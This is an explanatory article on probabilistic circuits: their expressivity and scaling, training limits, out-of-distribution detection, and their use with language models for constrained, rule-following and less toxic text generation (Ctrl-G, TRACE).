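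The circuits in the theorem are also more general than those in the 2020 manuscript. They can contain negative constants, and their internal units can compute squares that later cancel, so they need not be smooth and decomposable. Nobody knows of a polynomial-size decomposable circuit for determinants. The theorem therefore supports treating circuits as a common language for a strong form of marginal inference, but not the claim that every tractable model is a probabilistic circuit in the original sense.

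### How much larger must the circuit be?

Some structural properties add little to a circuit's size. Choi and colleagues show that smoothing a decomposable circuit increases its size at most quadratically. Requiring decomposability can increase size far more. Since computing marginals is #P-hard in general, some distributions with small unrestricted circuits have no small decomposable ones, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly powerful complexity classes that most researchers believe are all distinct.

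Under the same assumption, a function can have a small circuit for MAP but none for marginals (Theorem 35). The example is a product of small choices:

∏ᵢ (*Y*ᵢ · *Z*ᵢ₁ + (1 − *Y*ᵢ) · *Z*ᵢ₂)

Each *Y*ᵢ selects one of two yes/no variables, *Z*ᵢ₁ and *Z*ᵢ₂, and the same variable can appear in several factors. Only one term of each sum can be nonzero, so the circuit is deterministic. It is also consistent, and together these properties are enough for MAP. Summing out the *Y* variables leaves ∏ᵢ (*Z*ᵢ₁ + *Z*ᵢ₂). This product is zero if both variables in any pair are false; otherwise it doubles for each pair in which both are true. Summing it over all states solves a counting problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979.

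The reverse also happens (Theorem 36). A naive Bayes model with its class variable summed out has a linear-size circuit for marginals, but it has no polynomial-size circuit for MAP because its MAP queries are NP-hard. A smaller circuit for one query can therefore make another query impossible to answer efficiently, and neither family is always better.

Structured decomposability, the requirement that all products split variables in the same way, also limits what small circuits can represent. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* proves that some functions have polynomial-size decomposable circuits but no polynomial-size structured-decomposable ones.

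### Running larger circuits

Even a circuit of manageable size can run slowly on a GPU. In *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024) found that in a circuit with about 150 million edges, the sum layers took over 50 times as long as the product layers. Most product units fed 256 sum units, so the GPU kept loading the same values from memory. Their software, PyJuice, assigns a block of sum units to each of the GPU's processors, which loads each input once for the whole block. Working in blocks also turns much of the computation into matrix multiplication, for which GPUs have special hardware.

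On a hidden Markov model with 130 million edges, a training pass over 60,000 samples took 2.9 seconds with PyJuice, compared with 91.6 seconds with the group's earlier Juice.jl and 934.7 seconds with Dynamax, a library for hidden Markov models. PyJuice also used two to five times less memory than existing systems. It achieves these gains without reducing the number of edges in the circuits.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, reduced that number. A dense layer connects each of *h* hidden states to every other, so it needs *h*² weights. A Monarch layer arranges the states in a square grid and mixes them along one direction and then the other, which takes 2*h*^1.5 weights. The idea came from multiplying two circuits, since the product of two small dense layers already has this pattern, but with repeated weights. Zhang and colleagues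 let training adjust those weights separately.

In his 2025 talk, Van den Broeck said this cuts a model with 250,000 nodes from 69 billion parameters to 134 million. The paper's formula gives 268 million parameters for 262,144 states, which is twice his figure but still a 256-fold reduction. The smaller parameter count let the researchers increase the hidden size of their text model from 32,768 to 524,288.

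The next table shows their gains. Bits per character and bits per dimension measure how many bits a model needs to encode the data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices at each token (a word or word fragment). Lower is better in every row.

| Dataset and measure | Best earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Other generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | Flows 1.80–1.88; diffusion at most 1.47–1.61 |
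| One Billion Word, perplexity | 320.8 | 190.3 | Diffusion at most 40.2–137.9 |
| ImageNet32, lossless colour transform, bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | Flows 4.09–4.28; diffusion 3.72 |

Van den Broeck called the Text8 result "roughly on par" with flow and diffusion models, which fits the reported numbers. But Text8 has only 27 symbols, and the comparison leaves out autoregressive Transformers, the architecture behind GPT. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the better diffusion model far outperforms the circuit. On images, the Monarch circuit performs worse than RealNVP, a flow model from 2017. Circuits generate text faster, though, taking 0.017 seconds for 256 characters, compared with 3.6 seconds for one of the diffusion models.

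### Why bigger circuits stop improving

Zhang and colleagues also found that the performance of dense image circuits quickly leveled off as the circuits grew. In a Monarch text model, the researchers could remove up to 90 percent of the hidden states during computation without much loss. Extra states evidently don't help much if the trained model makes little use of them.

Researchers usually train circuits with expectation-maximization (EM), which estimates how much each branch contributed to each example and then adjusts the weights to match. For large datasets, they update the weights after each small batch of examples, which makes the estimates noisier. *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2025) derives a small-batch rule from full-data EM. The new rule in effect adapts the learning rate to each unit, whereas an earlier rule used one fixed rate for all parameters.

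Better training rules haven't removed the diminishing returns. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained tree-shaped circuits on image crops using Anemone, a recent small-batch EM algorithm that limits how much each batch can change the distribution. They measured mutual information, the number of bits that one part of an image reveals about the rest. A hidden variable with *h* states can carry at most log₂ *h* bits between the two parts, so doubling the states adds room for one more bit. Each doubling from 16 to 2,048 states added only 0.23 bits on average.

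With 2,048 states, the limit is 11 bits, but the circuits had learned an average of 3.62. Shao and Liu estimated that the data contained at least 8.37 bits, so the circuits still had unused capacity and had not captured all the information available. This suggests that training is a large part of the problem, at least for these circuits.

One reason is that hidden states can carry information only once they differ from one another. Shao and Liu prove that if all states start with identical parameters, standard training keeps them identical. Random starting values avoid this, but some starts are much better than others. The researchers measured how the circuits used their states early in training and used those measurements to pick better starts, which improved the final results at every size they tested.

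### The gap to Transformers

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* compares circuits with small Transformers and attributes the gap between them to two causes. The first is how the models produce a prediction. A hidden Markov model averages a fixed set of next-token distributions, one for each hidden state, so a token's probability can never exceed the highest probability that any of those distributions gives it. A Transformer computes an unrestricted score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, which makes sharp predictions easier.

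When the researchers gave a hidden Markov model this kind of output, it performed about as well as a two-layer Transformer on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. On a larger sample from Wikipedia, it did better than the ordinary version but worse than the Transformer. The modified model also lacks the sums and products that made exact marginals possible, so it loses the circuit's main advantage. The tests used at most 128 hidden states for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the restriction is probably much less severe in Monarch models with hundreds of thousands of states.

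The second cause is that a structured-decomposable circuit fixes in advance which groups of variables it combines, while a Transformer can use different earlier tokens for each input. In a synthetic test, some sequences contained copies of nearby tokens and others contained copies of distant ones. A circuit whose structure matched the data reached a loss of about 3.15, close to the Transformer's 3.02. With the wrong structure, the loss was about 6.3.

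The evidence from real text is weaker. The researchers also restricted Transformers to fixed connection patterns, which raised the loss on the Penn Treebank only from 3.818 to 3.827 or 3.871, so fixed connections alone seem unlikely to explain a large gap on that dataset.

Combining circuits with different structures should in theory increase capacity, since the result is decomposable but not structured decomposable. On mixed synthetic data, combining them reduced the loss from 6.219 to 5.431. On the Penn Treebank, the loss stayed at 6.527, so current training methods didn't turn the added capacity into better predictions there.

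A more direct remedy would be to let each sum unit's weights depend on the input. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, tried this by dividing the input space into regions, each with its own part of the circuit. The boundaries can run diagonally, so whether a point belongs to a region can depend on several variables. The integrals then no longer split at the product units, and exact inference becomes intractable. Sidheekh and Natarajan restore tractability by requiring the regions to split along the same groups of variables as the circuit. The simplest such regions are rectangular boxes, but approximating a single diagonal boundary can take many boxes.

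## Why does Van den Broeck think tractability matters for reliable AI?

Van den Broeck has made two different cases for tractability. In 2020, he and his co-authors proposed that machines should base their decisions on circuits. In talks in 2025 and 2026, he described systems in which a language model writes the text and a circuit estimates how that text will continue.

### Exact answers for risky decisions

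In the outline of their 2020 tutorial, Choi and colleagues list robotics, computer vision and speech recognition as areas where machines have to make decisions under uncertainty. They argue that "approximations without guarantees" would make those decisions brittle.

Suppose a delivery robot may cross a road only if the probability of a collision is below 1 percent. An approximate method returns 0.8 percent, but nobody knows how far off that could be, so the figure doesn't establish whether the robot may cross. Exact inference removes this doubt. It also handles missing inputs well. If a sensor fails, a circuit can sum over everything the sensor might have reported, while an ordinary neural network usually needs a guess in place of the missing reading. *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, a review on ICLR Blogposts that recommends circuits for estimating uncertainty, lists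 this among their main advantages.

But the exact answer is only the probability of a collision according to the model, and the model may be wrong. YooJung Choi makes this point about automated loan decisions in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy AI*. One way to check these decisions for gender bias is to compare the average decision for each gender, which requires knowing how applicants' features are distributed within each group. If the model has those distributions wrong, the averages will be wrong too, even when they are computed exactly.

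Choi deals with known problems by representing them in the model. If the decisions in the training data were biased, for example, the model can treat them as distorted records of hidden, fair decisions and infer the fair ones. The result depends on whether the model describes the distortion correctly.

### Unfamiliar data

In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) found that exact inference does not protect circuits from overconfidence, though researchers had generally assumed it would. They trained a circuit to classify photographs of house numbers, then tested it on other images. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of house numbers, the circuit flagged only 24 percent of the images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, as unfamiliar.

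An exact calculation can produce such high confidence because, under Bayes' rule, the classifier compares how well each digit explains the image. If "3" gives a photograph of a living room a density of 10⁻⁵⁰, "8" gives it 10⁻⁶⁰ and the other digits give it even less, the probability of "3" is almost 1, even though no digit explains the image well.

Checking the overall density can also fail to catch such images. Suppose a street has a jam on 10 percent of days, independently of other days. The most probable record of 100 days is the one without any jams, at 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. Any particular record with ten jams has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, even though ten is the expected number. A broken sensor that never reports a jam would therefore produce the most probable record.

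Ventola and colleagues instead estimate how much an answer depends on the particular weights the circuit has learned. They use dropout, which switches off random connections. An output that varies widely as different connections drop out is not trustworthy. Neural networks usually need many random runs to measure this variation, but in a circuit, formulas can compute the output's mean and variance in a single pass. Measured across all thresholds, the detection score for LSUN rose from 30.3 to 81.8 out of 100, close to the 84.9 achieved with 100 random runs.

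An ordinary neural network with dropout did better on two of the three unfamiliar datasets, though it needed 100 runs. The circuit method is meant to correct overconfident exact answers, but it only approximates the variance of the final class probabilities.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make better use of exact inference. They record the probabilities at many units inside the circuit, average them over a batch of new data, and compare the averages with their expected values. If the circuit is structured decomposable, it can supply these expected values directly, so the test needs no extra sample of familiar data. The test detected unfamiliar data better than the overall likelihood did on tabular data and handwritten digits. But it works on batches, so it can't judge a single input. It also compares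 new data with the circuit's own distribution, so a poorly fitted circuit could cause it to flag ordinary data as unfamiliar.

Other researchers try to repair the circuit after training. In *PeTeR*, Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026) adjust a trained circuit to do well on the worst distribution within a certain distance of the one it learned. This made circuits more robust to random and adversarial changes in the data. According to the review on ICLR Blogposts, another problem is that training fits the circuit to the joint distribution without ensuring calibrated conditional probabilities. (A model is calibrated if, for instance, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time.) The proposed correction uses fresh data to stretch or compress the inputs, and keeps the model a valid circuit.

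The 2020 argument therefore applies to errors in calculation but not to errors in the model. Circuits fit images and large-vocabulary text worse than the leading neural models, so someone who needs a reliable answer may have to choose between an exact answer from a worse model and an approximate answer from a better one.

### A circuit that looks ahead

Van den Broeck later avoided that choice by arguing for using both. In his 2025 talk, he described symbolic reasoning algorithms as correct on all problems but limited in scope and intractable, and transformers that reason in written steps as correct on many problems and unlimited in scope. He concluded that reasoning algorithms had gone wrong because they didn't learn at scale and weren't tractable, and that circuits could fix both problems. ETAPS's *Guy Van den Broeck*, the abstract of a talk he gave in April 2026 at TACAS, a conference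 on proving software correct, applies the idea to text generation, alignment, robot planning and mathematics. It describes the circuits as models that "approximate" a language model's future behaviour.

A language model writes one token at a time, which makes it hard to plan for a requirement that applies to the end of a text. Van den Broeck gives an example in an interview with Polgreen (2026), *The Weather in Australia Is Beautiful, the Kangaroos Are TACAS*. The title is what he says most tools would produce if someone asked for a sentence ending in "TACAS". These tools block any token that would break the rule but do nothing to steer the sentence towards its ending until the last moment, which he compares to braking just before a cliff.

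Bayes' rule gives the right way to steer:

p(next token | rule, text so far) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(rule met | next token, text so far)

In his example, the text so far is "It's a pain" and the rule is that the finished text must not be toxic. The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" a probability of 0.1. But the text has only a 0.1 chance of staying non-toxic after "in", compared with 0.8 after "to". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the more likely choice.

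The last factor is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens, and nobody knows a shortcut for computing this sum with a Transformer. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) therefore calculate the factor with a different model. Their system, Ctrl-G, uses a hidden Markov model trained on text sampled from the language model. Van den Broeck calls the smaller model a "digital twin" and admits to "abusing" Bayes' rule, because the two factors now come from different models.

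The user's rule takes the form of a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each token. The rule "the text must contain 'gets cold'" needs three states: nothing found yet, just read "gets", and phrase found. A text meets the rule if the machine finishes in the third state.

The two-day weather model from the previous section can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the only tokens are "jam" and "no jam", and the rule requires at least one jam. If the first token is "jam", the rule is already met, so the chance of meeting it is 1. If the first token is "no jam", there must be a jam on day two, which has probability 0.5 after a stormy day and 0.32 after an ordinary one. A first day without a jam is stormy with probability 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10, so the chance of meeting the rule is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.32 ≈ 0.34. If the language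 model assigns probability 0.8 to "no jam" and 0.2 to "jam", multiplying by these chances gives 0.27 and 0.2, which are much closer together.

For longer texts, the algorithm starts at the last position and works backwards, storing one such chance for every combination of hidden state and automaton state. The time to generate a text grows at most in proportion to *nmh*², where *n* is the number of tokens, *m* is the number of edges in the automaton (its possible moves between states), and *h* is the number of hidden states. The calculation is an expectation query on two circuits, which are compatible because the hidden Markov model and the automaton both split a text into its first token and the rest.

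### What Ctrl-G guarantees

If the rule can't be met after a given token, Ctrl-G computes a probability of exactly 0 and never chooses that token. The finished text therefore always meets the rule, however badly the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. A poor imitation makes the text less natural, because Ctrl-G then steers towards the wrong continuations.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 800 story passages. The models had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it, usually while including given phrases, keeping to a word limit, or both. Ctrl-G combined TULU2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with a hidden Markov model of 32,768 states. Human raters scored the quality of the text from 1 to 5 without knowing these rules.

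| Task | System | Mean quality | Rule met | Rule met and quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the story | GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continue the story | Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Fill a gap | GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Fill a gap | Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

Van den Broeck's summary was that Ctrl-G "wipes the floor with GPT4". That is fair when judging how well they obeyed the rules, but GPT-4 wrote better continuations. Every gap-filling text from Ctrl-G obeyed its rule, but about a fifth of them scored 3 or lower for quality.

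Another experiment shows that a model can be guaranteed to follow a rule and still give wrong answers. On 293 school maths problems, TULU2-7B had failed to use all the numbers in the question. When Ctrl-G forced it to use them all, accuracy rose by 3.4 points to 28.3 percent, so most solutions were still wrong.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the text-editing result is now mostly of historical interest. Newer tests have used newer open models, but the models they are compared with are also old. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies Ctrl-G to robot planning with Llama 3 8B. On one task in a simulated household, it beat every model on the benchmark's leaderboard, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, all from 2024. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) reports tests with Llama 3.1 and Qwen models, and reduces the computation needed for the guidance about 13-fold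 by keeping only the 200 most probable hidden states. These results don't show how much the method would help the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow such instructions much better without it.

### Do the guarantees need a probabilistic circuit?

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026), which Van den Broeck co-wrote, provides the strongest recent evidence. Locally constrained decoding, the standard method of blocking tokens that would break the rule, distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose a model starts a sentence with A 90 percent of the time and with B 10 percent of the time, and the required ending follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.9. B should then start 0.09 / (0.009 + 0.09) ≈ 91 percent of the sentences with that ending. But both starts are allowed, so locally constrained decoding still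 picks A 90 percent of the time and then forces the unlikely ending onto it.

The standard method can also let a model reach the token limit before it completes its output. When writing JSON, a common data format, the model may keep opening brackets, each of them legal, without closing any.

Dang and colleagues solve these problems separately. Their first method uses only the automaton to block every token after which the text can no longer be finished within the limit. A second method adds a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely a valid ending is. They ran all the methods with several partial texts at once, repeatedly dropping unpromising texts and copying promising ones. This corrects more of the bias as the number of texts grows.

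They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write function calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. With 16 partial texts, standard blocking produced valid JSON 95.4 percent of the time, and both new methods did so every time. The share of fully correct calls rose much less, from 69.7 percent to 71.6 percent with the larger hidden Markov model. On database queries with eight partial texts, standard blocking reached 67.2 percent, the automaton alone 69.0 percent, and the automaton with a hidden Markov model 69.1 percent. With a single text, the hidden Markov model worsened the results.

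These results make the probabilistic part look less important than Van den Broeck's talks suggest. The automaton alone gives the full guarantee and makes generation only 10 percent slower than unrestricted writing, while adding a hidden Markov model makes it 3 to 10 times slower. The hidden Markov model mainly helps when there are few partial texts to choose from, or when the rule concerns content. Standard blocking accepts a nonsensical sentence that ends in "TACAS", and the automaton can't detect the nonsense either.

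The guarantee also depends on writing the rule as an automaton of manageable size. For the database queries, a deterministic automaton over tokens was too large to fit in memory. Dang and colleagues instead used a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states. It needed about 32,000 states. Ctrl-G's algorithm can't handle nondeterministic automata.

Van den Broeck advised Polgreen's readers to keep the logic simple. His example was a house-price model that must never predict a lower price for a larger house than for an otherwise identical smaller one. He said that enforcing even this simple rule makes predictions more accurate.

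### Toxicity can only be estimated

No automaton defines toxicity, so the "It's a pain" example needs another method. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) replace the automaton with a simple classifier that gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights. This form is restrictive, but it lets them exactly calculate the expected score of all future texts under the hidden Markov model.

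So the calculation is exact, but it uses approximations of both the language model and toxicity. The toxicity classifier, for instance, gives the word "kill" the same weight in "kill the process" as in a threat. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers are more accurate than theirs.

TRACE works well anyway. The researchers generated 25 continuations for each prompt and counted how often an automatic scoring service rated at least one as toxic. For GPT-2 Large, TRACE reduced this rate from 25.4 percent to 2.6 percent, or to 1.6 percent with stronger steering. For Gemma-2B, the rate fell from 23 percent to 2 percent. Generation took about 10 percent longer, and training a classifier for a new attribute took seconds. A 2 percent rate is good for a filter, but not a guarantee, and both language models are small by current standards.

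### Other ways to get reliable output

Van den Broeck told Polgreen that the main alternative is to spend billions on training models to give correct answers. Training can improve qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, though it guarantees none of them. On GPT-2 Large, a standard method of training on preferences matched TRACE's 2.6 percent but produced less varied text.

The two approaches can also work together. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes using Ctrl-G during reinforcement learning to make Qwen3 models use phrases, such as "working backwards", that they seldom produce unprompted. Because the circuit's influence on each token is known, the training algorithm can correct for it. The models improved at mathematics.

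In the same interview, Van den Broeck mentioned that some people think scaling alone is hitting a wall, and called GPT-5 "perhaps a bit of a disappointment". Later results don't suggest that progress has stalled. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced a reasoning test in "ARC-AGI-3", the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". These scores don't separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, but they weaken any case for circuits that relies on language models stalling. Van den Broeck also argued that only two or three companies can win a contest of scale, so everyone else needs to get more out of small models. That argument doesn't depend on language models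 stalling. He said his group had doubled the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on robot planning tasks.

Another option is to generate a thousand outputs and pick the best. If a program can check the rule, it can discard every output that breaks it. The remaining texts follow exactly the distribution that Ctrl-G approximates, which is why Dang and colleagues used this method as their standard of comparison. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the model succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of one in a thousand means a thousand attempts on average. GPT-4 averaged 57 percent when continuing stories under a rule, which means fewer than two. In the text-editing test, Zhang and colleagues drew 128 samples from each model but kept the most probable one, whether or not it obeyed the rule. Checking the samples first would probably have narrowed GPT-4's gap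 considerably.

Checking finished outputs can also cover properties far beyond what an automaton can express. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so the reliability of the model that wrote it doesn't matter. But the model may never find a valid proof, whereas Ctrl-G always produces a text that obeys its rule if one exists within the token limit. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question, just as a user of Ctrl-G has to choose the right rule.
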